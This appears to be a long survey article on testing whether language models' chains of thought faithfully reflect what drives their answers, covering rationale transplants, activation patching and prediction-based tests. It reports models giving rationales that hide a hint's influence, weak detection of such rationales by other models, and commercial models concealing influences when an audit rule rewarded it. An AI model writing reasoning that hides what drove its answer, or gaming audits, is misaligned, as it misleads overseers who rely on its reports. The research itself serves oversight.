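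The result depends on whether the model receiving a partial rationale must answer immediately or can continue reasoning. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave rationales from stronger models to weaker ones in ten cumulative portions. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, they recorded the first portion at which the weaker model became correct. In 94.5 per cent of cases where it had to answer immediately, the weaker model first became correct at or after the point where the text gave the correct answer. When it could continue reasoning, it became correct before that point in 88 per cent of cases. Some of those successes did not depend on the transplanted text, since the weaker models could solve between 16 and 46 per cent of the problems unaided. Still, forcing an answer in the middle of a calculation can miss the influence of an unfinished argument,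 so a test for copying should also let the model continue.

Copying matters less on multiple-choice questions. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, removed every sentence that declared an answer from fixed rationales. For the pair of models they tested, accuracy did not change measurably on two datasets and fell by about half a point on a third. When they removed more and more text from the end, accuracy declined steadily, with no sudden drop when the concluding text was removed. Their questions contained no hints, so this is only indirect evidence about hinted rationales.

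In one set of experiments by Wang and Wei, models answered 50 per cent of questions correctly without a rationale and 84 per cent with one. Shuffling the sentences left accuracy at almost 84 per cent, and shuffling all the words lowered it only to 70 per cent. A rationale can therefore affect the answer mainly through suggestive words and short phrases, rather than because the model follows the argument step by step. In a crossed design, all of this influence would still count as an indirect effect.

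### Transplanting one sentence at a time

Macar and colleagues tested how a hint's influence builds up over a rationale. In October 2025 they gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and sampled 100 answers with and without a professor's hint towards a wrong option. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of that option by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they hand-picked a rationale that ended in the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint.

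The researchers cut each rationale after its first sentence, placed that sentence after a version of the question without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then three, and so on to the end. Each cut after sentence k has a clear estimand, the effect of having the hint in the prompt only while the model writes the first k sentences. This avoids the recanting-witness problem, because no part of the text has to exist in two versions at once.

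The rate of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an earlier post on the same work, describes a question on which the first 8 of 30 sentences raise the rate from 10 to 30 per cent. Macar and colleagues call this *nudged reasoning*. On their account, the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider a step, and the biases accumulate. Consistent with this account, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30 per cent less often when the prompt contained a hint.

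If the model had only copied the rationale's conclusion, the curves would have stayed near the base rate until the rationale stated an answer, and then jumped. A gradual rise in individual rationales is good evidence that earlier sentences also matter. A gradual rise in the average over rationales would be weaker evidence, because jumps at different points can average out to a smooth slope.

### A rise that selection would produce anyway

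The rising curves are less informative about the *hint*, because Macar and colleagues chose only rationales that ended in the hinted answer. Such rationales would produce a rising curve even if no prompt had ever contained a hint.

Suppose a model answers C 20 per cent of the time without a hint. Half of its rationales have an opening that favours C, and 35 per cent of these end in C, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. Seven in eight of the rationales that end in C therefore have a favourable opening. If a researcher transplants the openings of all the rationales that end in C, the model answers C in about 31 per cent of runs (7/8 × 0.35 + 1/8 × 0.05). The opening alone thus raises the rate from 20 to 31 per cent, and the rate will be close to 100 per cent if the transplanted text includes the stated answer.

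The solution is to transplant *all* the hinted rationales, including those that resisted the hint, and average the results. Let R₁…ₖ(1) be the first k sentences written with the hint. The hint's effect through those sentences is

G(k) = E[Y(0, R₁…ₖ(1))] − E[Y(0, R(0))]

where the model continues without the hint after sentence k. For rationales written without a hint, the same average would be zero at every k, because cutting the model's own text and continuing under the same prompt is just ordinary sampling. Any consistent rise in G(k) is therefore due to the hint. A researcher who wants to study only successful rationales could compare them with unhinted ones that reached the same answer.

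Other evidence does connect the curves to the hint. According to the earlier post, the sentences that most raised the rate of hinted answers also tended to be those the hint had made more probable. Nudging predicts this pattern, which selecting for the final answer would not obviously produce.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, applied the procedure to 40 silent rationales from the same model. They compared a bare statement of a wrong answer with a fabricated clinical claim that supported one. With the clinical claim, the median rationale made the wrong answer at least 50 per cent likely about a third of the way through (0.35), compared with 0.72 for the bare statement. They note that they cannot tell how much of the late rise is just the usual way a model settles on an answer, because they had no matched rationales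 from prompts without a misleading sentence. The bare statement is closer to a professor's hint, so the slow accumulation that Macar and colleagues describe may be less typical than their curves suggest.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also tried the reverse, taking rationales in which the model had resisted the misleading sentence and placing them after a prompt that contained it. By the end of the text, the median probability of the wrong answer was 3 per cent for clinical claims but 28 per cent for bare statements. This is some evidence of a direct effect, since the statement in the prompt could still lead the model to the wrong answer despite a complete rationale for another. But the model could continue reasoning after the transplanted text, so it may have written a new argument before answering. These rationales are also not R(0), because the model wrote them with the misleading sentence in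 the prompt.

Macar and colleagues also estimate a share of mediation without moving text. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose CVs differed only in names, which suggested different ethnicities and genders. In a regression on ordinary runs, the presence of 16 kinds of sentence accounted for 77.5 per cent of the names' effect on average. This share is not an indirect effect in the sense used here, because the rest of the text can influence both which sentences appear and what the model decides. Crossing could estimate an indirect effect, but a rationale often repeats the candidate's name, so the researcher would have to change the name before moving the text.

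### Deciding before writing the argument

A subtler version of the copying objection is that a model might settle on the hinted answer early and then write a one-sided argument that would lead any reader, including the same model without the hint, to that answer. The transplanted rationale would then produce a gradual rise even with no stated conclusion to copy.

Models often reach their answer well before they state it. *Concise-9B* (2026) interrupted reasoning at intervals and forced an answer. In rationales that ended correctly, about two thirds of the reasoning came after the forced answer had settled on the final one. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that the answer often became fixed in a single step, with up to 87 per cent of the reasoning tokens still to come. Cutting a rationale just before it states an answer may therefore leave in a lot of text that the model wrote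 after its answer was fixed. A stricter test would cut the rationale before the forced answer settles.

Transplanting a rationale removes part of the problem, because only the words move to the new prompt and the network recomputes its activations without the hint. A decision that existed only in the original activations therefore cannot produce an indirect effect. If the part of a hinted rationale that precedes any stated answer changes the model's answer, something in its wording must favour the new answer.

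But this does not show why the model wrote those words. Macar and colleagues accept that their findings are partly evidence of post-hoc reasoning, since the hint encourages arguments for the hinted answer. They still regard the process as genuine but biased reasoning, and note that hints fail to change the answer more than 80 per cent of the time. That figure does not settle which it is, because a model could ignore the hint on most questions and adopt it outright on the rest. The gradual rise is good evidence against the claim that the last line alone accounts for the effect, but much weaker evidence against the claim that the model chose its conclusion first.

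### Reading a rationale that hides its cause

When a hint changes the answer through a rationale that doesn't mention it, a reader sees the argument that led the model to its answer but not what produced that argument. Correcting a false step in the argument may still change the answer, but the reader cannot assume that the model would have found the argument convincing, or thought of it at all, without the hint.

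Checking a rationale's logic may not help much in detecting a nudge. In informal tests described in *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, weaker models found nothing wrong with nudged rationales, and frontier models often agreed with the flawed reasoning even though they could easily answer the same questions on their own. Hinted and unhinted rationales do differ statistically, since a classifier that used only word frequencies told them apart with 65 to 75 per cent accuracy, but this is too unreliable for judging a single rationale.

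Removing the hint after the model has written its rationale is not enough either. In the four-number example, this lowers the probability of the hinted answer from 0.80 to 0.50, which is still above the 0.20 of an ordinary run. An overseer who suspects that part of a prompt has biased an answer should remove that part and have the model reason again from the beginning.

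## Tests that intervene on internal activations

A transplant moves only the words of a rationale. Researchers can also leave every word in place and overwrite the activations, to test whether the model uses what it computed at a particular step. That may be more than the words of the step express.

### How activation patching works

At every token position, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Each of the network's layers adds to this list. In *activation patching*, a researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies some of these numbers from one run into the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

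1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the activations at a chosen position and layer with the saved ones.
3. Check how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the output changes only if the copied activations carry information about the landmark. The patch would not identify the parts of the network that recognise English, because both prompts are in English.

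*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats such experiments on language models as mediation analysis. In its example, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4 per cent of the time and "he" 3.1 per cent. After "The man said that", the figures are 2.4 and 31.5 per cent. The paper measures how much of this kind of shift passes through individual parts of the network.

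The notation for natural effects still applies if a set of activations H replaces the rationale R. Copying activations from the run without the feature into the run with it gives the total indirect effect, Y(1, H(1)) − Y(1, H(0)). Interpretability researchers call this *noising*, and it tests whether the activations are necessary for the behaviour. *Denoising* copies in the opposite direction and gives the pure indirect effect, Y(0, H(1)) − Y(0, H(0)), which tests whether they are sufficient. Researchers can compute both H(0) and H(1) for the same input and run the model with either one, so they need no cross-world assumption about H.

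### The same words with different activations

Patching can further divide a hint's direct effect by isolating the part that passes through activations at the rationale's positions. In the four-number example, adding the hint to the prompt while using a rationale written without it raises the probability of the hinted answer from 0.20 to 0.35.

The researcher can repeat the hinted run and overwrite the activations at the rationale's positions, in every layer, with those from the unhinted run. If the probability falls from 0.35 to 0.25, then 0.10 of the direct effect depended on unstated computation at those positions. The remaining 0.05 reached the answer from the prompt by other routes. The unhinted prompt should contain a neutral sentence with as many tokens as the hint, so that every later token keeps its position.

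*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) provides some evidence that the activations at a token can carry information that the token itself does not express. In one experiment, the researchers changed the prompt and then patched activations only at tabs, indents and newlines. In Gemma-4-E4B-it, this recovered 11.4 per cent of the change in the output distribution. Patching the wording of the question as well raised the figure to 16.2 per cent. Patching the same number of random tokens consistently recovered less.

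### Patching a stated step

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, patched individual steps in rationales that the model had written itself. They used lookup problems about invented names. A prompt might state that Blick's teacher is Grunkum and Grunkum's neighbour is Tavo, then ask for the neighbour of Blick's teacher. The model had to write each intermediate name as a numbered step before answering. There were 50 problems at each length from two to six steps.

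For each step, they made a second prompt with one fact changed, for example making Dorvel Blick's teacher. They saved the activations at the point where the model wrote "Dorvel", copied them into the original run where it had written "Grunkum", and let the model continue. The original prompt also gave Dorvel's neighbour, so the model could still look it up after the patch. They counted a patch as successful only if the final answer was Dorvel's neighbour.

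The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, with patches in layer 8 of 36 where a single layer applies.

| Intervention | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Patch the stated step | 76.9% |
| Edit the name in the text instead | 88.2% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt and rewrite the rationale | 83% |
| Patch a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |
| Patch in a name from another problem, and get that name as the answer | 1–15%, depending on the layer |

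The main strength of this design is that it counts only a specific new answer, since a patch that merely damages the computation will usually produce some other wrong answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat the 83 per cent as a ceiling and report that the step patches reach about 96 per cent of it, although 76.9 divided by 83 is about 93 per cent.

If X is the changed fact and Y=1 is the answer it implies, the 76.9 per cent is a pure indirect effect through the activations at one step and one layer, because the prompt still contains the original fact and the unpatched run never gives the new answer. These activations are therefore usually sufficient to change the answer. But the written name may not be the only thing that matters, because the copied activations may also contain other things the model worked out from the changed prompt, such as the next name.

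### Why text editing gives a higher figure

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates causal faithfulness and that its scores are upper bounds. In the 851 cases given both tests, 111 answers changed as predicted only after the text edit and 14 only after the patch, so the tests agreed on about 85 per cent. The share of answers that changed as predicted was higher for text editing than for patching, by 20.2 percentage points on two-step problems and 6.6 on six-step problems.

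But the two interventions change different things, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane acknowledge. A text edit replaces the name in the model's context and so changes every layer, while a patch leaves the original name in the context. A patch in layer 8 also leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so later tokens can still pick up "Grunkum" from those layers and "Dorvel" from the rest. Some of the 11-point gap could therefore come from information that the model reads in the early layers, which is still a use of the written step.

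The effect of patching disappeared by layer 20, probably because the relevant information had already moved from the step to later tokens. Late patches also mostly failed in Kang and colleagues' addition task. A patch that covers every layer of the step would be a better comparison with a text edit. If its success rate were also about 88 per cent, the choice of layer would explain the gap.

This also complicates a proposed test of where reasoning takes place. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) predicts that if reasoning runs mainly through the visible text, interventions on the text should have the strongest influence. Text edits do have more influence here, but every text edit also changes the hidden states computed from it, so the larger effect does not show whether reasoning runs mainly through the text or through the hidden states.

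### When components compensate for each other

Many patching studies test one component of the network at a time, which can give misleading results when components interact. A component is "active" if it has its value from the run with the feature. Suppose component A raises the score of the correct answer by 1.0 when active, and component B is a backup that raises it by 0.7 only when A is inactive. In another network, the score rises only when both components are active.

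| | Neither active | Only A | Only B | Both | Loss from removing A | Loss from removing B | Gain from restoring A | Gain from restoring B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B is a backup** | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| **Both are needed** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

When one component backs up the other, the effects of removing each component separately add up to only 0.3, against a total effect of 1.0, while the effects of restoring each separately add up to 1.7. When both components are needed, the two sums are 2.0 and 0. All these measurements are correct, but removal measures the total indirect effect and restoration measures the pure indirect effect. For A in the first row, the total indirect effect of 0.3 is the pure indirect effect of 1.0 plus an interaction of −0.7.

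In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in GPT-2. They studied prompts such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". One attention head, a unit that moves information between positions, had a pure effect of 2.575 on the score for the correct name. Its interaction with the rest of the network was −2.281, so its total indirect effect was only 0.294. They call this total indirect effect the "natural indirect effect", whereas Zaman and Srivastava use that name for the pure effect.

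Adding up the effects of disabling single components therefore does not predict the effect of disabling a group. Disabling all 144 heads lowered the score by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from disabling only the 26 heads that earlier research had identified as responsible for the task. Some of the other heads raised the score while those 26 were working but pushed the model towards the wrong name when the 26 were disabled.

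Researchers had already observed such backups. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that disabling one attention layer led another to increase its contribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this compensation in several model families, though it was incomplete and varied widely between prompts. A recent method reduces the problem by holding later components at their original values so they cannot compensate. In the GPT-2 task, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, first measured an effect of 0.14 for the main group of heads and 0.74 for their backups. With later components held fixed, the effects were 1.16 and 0.60.

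According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), models often run several reasoning pathways in parallel while writing a chain of thought. These pathways can back each other up, so a patch, like a text edit, may fail on a step that the model used in the ordinary run. Therefore, not all of the 23 per cent of patches that failed in Qwen3-4B are evidence of unused steps.

### Patching a whole rationale

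Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, compared a prompt that contained a rationale with one that did not. They copied activations from the second run into the rationale's positions in the first, one layer at a time, and measured the drop in the log-probability of a reference answer. As a control, they patched the same number of random positions outside the rationale. If d_R is the drop from patching the rationale and d_C is the drop from the control, their CoT Mediation Index is

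CMI = max(0, d_R − d_C) / (d_R + d_C)

The index counts negative drops as zero and is set to zero when both drops are tiny. Drops of 0.6 and 0.2 give an index of 0.5, but so do drops of 0.006 and 0.002, so the index is not the share of an effect that passes through the rationale. The drop from patching the rationale, d_R, by itself estimates a total indirect effect of including the rationale, through the activations at one layer. Subtracting d_C, the drop from patching random positions, assumes that d_C reflects only general damage from patching. But these positions include the question, and if patching the question causes a larger drop than patching the rationale, the index is zero even when the answer depends on both.

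Across about 20 yes-or-no questions, the average index for Qwen3-4B was 0.0000, and no layer had a positive average. This seems to contradict the 76.9 per cent that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found for the same model, but in this experiment Qwen3-4B did not write the rationales. The prompts contained facts and intermediate questions supplied with the dataset. The prompt without a rationale was also shorter, so the matching positions in it held different words or did not exist. The two inputs were therefore much further apart than two prompts that differ in a single fact. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove an upper limit on interactions that rises with this distance, so interactions may have distorted the index more.

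The contradiction therefore comes from comparing different estimands, and is probably not evidence that Qwen3-4B ignores its own reasoning. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low index at one layer may mean that the model had already drawn information from the rationale in an earlier layer. Some of their other results are weaker still. They report that models almost completely bypassed the rationale on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but the only "rationale" in those prompts was the sentence "Let's think step by step." In their main table, the rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, which suggests a copying error.

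### Difficulty and the role of the rationale

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, combined the inserted-mistake test with measurements of activations. With an error inserted in one step of its rationale, Gemma-2-9B-IT gave a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time on school mathematics, 22.3 per cent on general-knowledge questions and 40.9 per cent on a harder set of reasoning tasks. Changing numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5 per cent of the time on difficult arithmetic problems, so the type of edit does not explain the whole increase. When people labelled a random sample, the rates for the first three datasets were 0, 15 and 24 per cent, in the same order but over a smaller range.

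These figures are total effects of the edited step, and they cover only questions that the model originally answered correctly. The pattern was less regular in a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose rates were 5.1, 2.7 and 16.8 per cent.

A small classifier predicted with 86.2 per cent accuracy, from Gemma's activations, whether an error would reach the answer. Jia and Mu then added the direction associated with this outcome to the residual stream, but this did not reliably change the model's behaviour. Adding a combination of eight directions changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where the error had reached the answer. This technique, called *steering*, estimates the effect of the added directions, so a null result does not rule out an effect of other activations at the same position.

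Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found a different relationship with difficulty. In Qwen3-4B, the success rate of patches stayed between 75 and 79 per cent as problems grew from two steps to six. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it was 54.8 per cent overall and fell from 68.4 per cent for two-step problems to 29.7 per cent for six-step ones. They interpret this drop as the weaker model's steps turning into narration as problems get harder.

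A simpler explanation is that the smaller model made mistakes after the patch. It had to complete every remaining lookup correctly to reach the predicted answer. If each lookup succeeded 90 per cent of the time, five in a row would succeed only 59 per cent of the time. The text-editing score stayed 9 to 19 points higher throughout, so it must also have fallen, from at least 77 per cent to at most 49. Jia and Mu, by contrast, count any wrong answer as a sign that the model followed the error. Mistakes after the intervention therefore raise their measure and lower the one Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane use, even if both models depend on their rationales equally.

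### Patches that carry more than the intended content

A patch can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to the information it is supposed to carry. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) took activations from single tokens of a rationale and inserted them into a run that prompted the model for an answer with no working. At least one patch produced the correct answer for more than 99 per cent of school mathematics problems. Without a rationale or a patch, the models solved only 9 to 20 per cent of them.

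That figure takes the best result across every token and half the layers. Single patches in LLaMA 3.1 8B succeeded about 20 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the group of layers. Patches from verbs worked more often (41.8 per cent) than patches from numbers used in a calculation (13.2 per cent), and successful patches often led the model to write out its reasoning. A patch may therefore work by prompting the model to reason step by step rather than by carrying the solution. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced successful patches with random numbers of the same overall size, 20.7 per cent still worked. Patching in activations from a rationale about another problem would test this explanation better than random numbers do.

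Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used a control of this kind to study explanations that models give after answering. These explanations come too late to affect the answer, so they are not rationales in the sense used here. A sentence attributing a wrong option to an expert made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh then held the answer fixed, changed which option the expert had named, and tested whether this information from the answering run affected the explaining run. This test measures a controlled direct effect of the hint on the explanation. Changing the named option also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer, so the design cannot separate the effect of the option named from the effect of agreement.

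Copying activations from the deciding run into the explaining run shifted the explanation's next-word probabilities by 0.194 on the study's scale. Activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted them by 0.189, so almost all of the effect was a general response to copying in activations.

In another test, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that predicted very accurately which option the expert had named. Removing it from Llama-3.2-3B had a small but clear effect on the explanation. Removing a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect. Only Llama-3.2-1B met the study's criterion for a specific effect, and only on one of two interventions. In that case, the intervention changed the activations about three times as much as one control and twelve times as much as the other, so the larger effect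 may be due to the larger edit.

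## Tests by prediction and tests with a known cause

People often read an explanation to learn how its author would decide similar cases. A customer who hears that a bank refused her a loan because of her low income will expect a different decision if her income rises, and the same decision if she moves house. Researchers can test a language model's explanation by showing it to a reader and asking what the model would answer if the question were slightly different. An explanation that helps the reader predict this answer has *counterfactual simulatability*. The test doesn't require researchers to divide any effect into direct and indirect parts.

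### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Mayne and colleagues ran this test on 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it might read a description of a patient and decide whether the patient has heart disease.
2. The researchers choose another case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain.
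3. A second language model, the reader, sees both questions and the model's answer to the original one, and predicts its answer to the other.
4. The reader predicts again, this time with the explanation.
5. The model answers the changed question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The third step provides a baseline, since a reader can often guess the new answer from the old one. If A₀ is the reader's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

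normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A score of 1 means the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 means it does not help, and a negative score means it misleads the reader.

Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets and averaged the results over five readers. Explanations improved predictions for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5 to about 82 per cent, a normalised gain of 35 per cent. The lowest normalised gain was 11 per cent, for the smallest Qwen 3 model.

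Despite these averages, about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run over four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight on, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. On moral dilemmas, the average normalised gain was only 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent on questions about diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30 per cent, meaning that the model's explanations made readers' predictions worse.

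The score also depends on the reader. Without an explanation, all five readers often predicted that the answer would change when it did not, and explanations made this mistake less common. The three weaker readers gained 11 to 12 points, about a third of the possible improvement, and the two stronger ones gained about 5 points, slightly less than a quarter. Part of the measured gain therefore comes from correcting the weaker readers' tendency to predict too many changes.

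### The estimand depends on the set of questions

Let q be the original question, A(q) the model's answer and R(q) its rationale. Let C(q) be the set of changed questions, q′ a question drawn from it, and h the reader's prediction. The estimand is

G = P(h(q, A(q), R(q), q′) = A(q′)) − P(h(q, A(q), q′) = A(q′))

G is the gain in predictive accuracy, averaged over the original questions and C(q). Every term comes from ordinary runs, so estimating G requires no hybrids and no cross-world assumption. But the result applies only to the chosen reader and set.

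Suppose a model refuses loans to anyone under 25 and otherwise decides by income, but its rationales mention only income. Without the rationale, a reader predicts its decisions correctly 60 per cent of the time. With the rationale, the reader is right 90 per cent of the time when the changed question alters the applicant's income, but only 40 per cent when it alters their age. If a share a of the changed questions alter age, then

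G = 0.30(1 − a) − 0.20a = 0.30 − 0.50a

The same rationales can therefore score anything from 0.30 to −0.20, depending on the set. No value of a is correct in general. A researcher looking for age discrimination would choose a set in which age changes often, while a customer planning to reapply next year with a higher salary would care more about income.

Mayne and colleagues drew their changed questions from real data to avoid three problems. Changing one concept at a time cannot test whether an explanation captures how concepts interact. Inserting random words or letting a language model edit freely can produce incoherent questions. Large changes can test knowledge that the explanation does not cover. In their example of the last problem, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea. To predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the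 reader must also know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. When they tested Qwen3-32B with cases that differed in up to five features, the normalised gain fell steadily as the number of differences grew.

The gain also depends on what the baseline reader sees. The smallest Qwen 3 model had the lowest gain of all 18 models in the main test. In a further test of the Qwen 3 family, the researchers hid the original question and answer from the baseline reader, and the same model had the highest gain in its family. It gave nearly the same answer to every question, so seeing one answer greatly helped a reader predict the others, with or without an explanation.

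### The mention test as a single changed question

The mention test is a prediction test in which C(q) contains only one question, the original with the hint removed. Suppose the reader predicts that the model would not choose the hinted option without the hint if, according to the rationale, the hint decided the answer. Otherwise the reader predicts the same answer. When the answer switches, this reader is right exactly when V=1, and a reader who has no rationale and always predicts the same answer is always wrong. The gain on switched answers is therefore 1 − S, where S is the silent share.

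Prediction tests usually also include cases in which the answer stays the same. In those cases, a rationale that credits the hint misleads the reader. If a share s of the hinted answers switch, and the rationale credits the hint in a share m of the rest, the gain over all hinted answers is

G = s(1 − S) − (1 − s)m

With s = 0.75 and an acknowledgment rate of 40 per cent in both groups, G is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. A model that always acknowledged the hint would score perfectly on the mention test, but its G would be only 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

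### Training models to be predictable

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model for rationales that let a reader predict the model's answer to a changed question. If the reader predicts incorrectly, the model rewrites the rationale until the reader succeeds, with up to ten attempts. Training then makes the successful version more likely and the failed one less likely.

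In one setting, the model's question contained a hint and the changed question did not. Hase and Potts scored the reader by the geometric mean of two rates, the share of hint-influenced answers it detected and the share of other answers it correctly judged uninfluenced. On four datasets, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points for gpt-oss-120b. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the reader's detection rate rose from 12 to 87 per cent while false alarms stayed below 3 per cent, so the model had not simply learned to credit every hint. A reader given no rationales did no better after training, so the improvement came from the rationales.

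One question was whether a woman was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband had been saving, and the user suggested that she wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the user, and its rationale was that the offence was minor. After training, it gave the same answer, but its rationale was that the act was inconsiderate and likely to be judged unacceptable, and that it would adopt the user's view instead. A reader can tell from the new rationale that the answer would have been different without the suggestion.

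Training achieved much less in the other setting, which used ordinary related questions written by a language model. These questions might ask for the least instead of the most, or name different entities. The rationales' contribution to the reader's accuracy rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on the sentence pairs and from 1.5 to 3 points on questions about justice. On two other datasets, the reader improved just as much without the rationales, because the model's answers had become easier to predict. Hase and Potts found no improvement on MMLU's general-knowledge questions.

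Training on hints did not help with ordinary related questions, nor did training on those questions help with hints. Training on hints also mostly failed to carry over to hints *against* an option, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose only from 53 to 57 on these, compared with 34 to 72 on hints in favour of an option.

Training on a poorly chosen set could even teach a model to conceal influences. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a test in which a model reports how much each factor in a question influenced its answer, and researchers can check only some of the factors. If they check only those that the model reports as important, even an accurate report loses points on average, because each check relies on a few noisy runs. For a factor that changes the answer half the time,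 checked with three runs, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.08. A model that reports no influence avoids the check and loses no points. When the researchers made the payoffs explicit, commercial models almost always hid influences under this rule and reported them truthfully when the checks did not depend on the report. Zhang and colleagues recommend reserving at least some checks for factors chosen regardless of what the model reports.

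### Predicting well without mediating

A reader can sometimes predict a model's answers accurately from a rationale that has no effect on them. Suppose a model applies a fixed income threshold as it reads a loan application, writes a rationale that states the threshold correctly, and then decides without using the rationale. A reader can predict every decision from the rationale, so G is large. But replacing the rationale would not change any decision, so its indirect effects are zero. Conversely, a rationale that does not mention a hint can carry the hint's whole effect on the answer and still lead the reader to a wrong prediction.

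Mayne and colleagues' data contain a clear example of prediction without mediation. They replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The replacement cannot have influenced the original model's answer, but it helped the reader nearly as much. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the replacements. Across five model families, the replacements retained 88 to 95 per cent of the gain.

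Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remaining 5 to 12 per cent, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. This reading seems reasonable, since the difference appeared in every family, even when the other model was stronger. But most of the gain required no such knowledge. Models trained on similar data may weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways, so one model's explanation could describe another's criteria fairly accurately.

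Rationales written before the answer did not do better. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanation addressed to the user was a better guide than the chain of thought, although the chain of thought had more opportunity to shape the answer. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the relevant parts were harder to find in the chain of thought because it was longer, averaging 722 words against the explanation's 135.

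Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) prove in *SIFT* that if a model that uses its rationale and a model that ignores it respond identically to every intervention in a behavioural test, nothing computed from those responses can distinguish them. This is close to a truism. How much it rules out depends on the interventions, since a transplant can distinguish models that ordinary runs cannot.

### Building a case with a known reason

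In most studies of faithfulness, researchers can't check their measures because nobody knows which rationales were faithful. One solution is to build cases in which the researcher fixes the model's reason in advance. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did this with knowledge editing in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*.

One test uses two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. In one version Rihanna is a researcher, and in the other she is a lawyer. Both answer "No" to the question "Is Rihanna a singer?" An explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. For the first version, a good measure should therefore score the researcher explanation higher than the lawyer explanation. The *diagnosticity* of a measure is the share of such pairs that it ranks correctly, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

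In the main experiments, they edited the model by stating the false fact in its prompt, and wrote the explanations to match. The table shows the percentage of pairs that five measures for chains of thought ranked correctly, first for Qwen2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B. CC-SHAP compares the input words that mattered for the answer with those that mattered for the explanation. The other four measures are versions of Lanham and colleagues' edits, scored by how far they shift the answer's probability.

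| Measure | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 75 / 42 | 50 / 30 | 47 / 29 | 49 / 47 |
| Filler tokens | 82 / 28 | 55 / 55 | 43 / 27 | 52 / 47 |
| Inserted mistake | 49 / 41 | 58 / 60 | 58 / 42 | 44 / 55 |
| Paraphrase | 56 / 56 | 56 / 51 | 61 / 58 | 51 / 54 |
| CC-SHAP | 56 / 60 | 32 / 94 | 54 / 51 | 49 / 54 |

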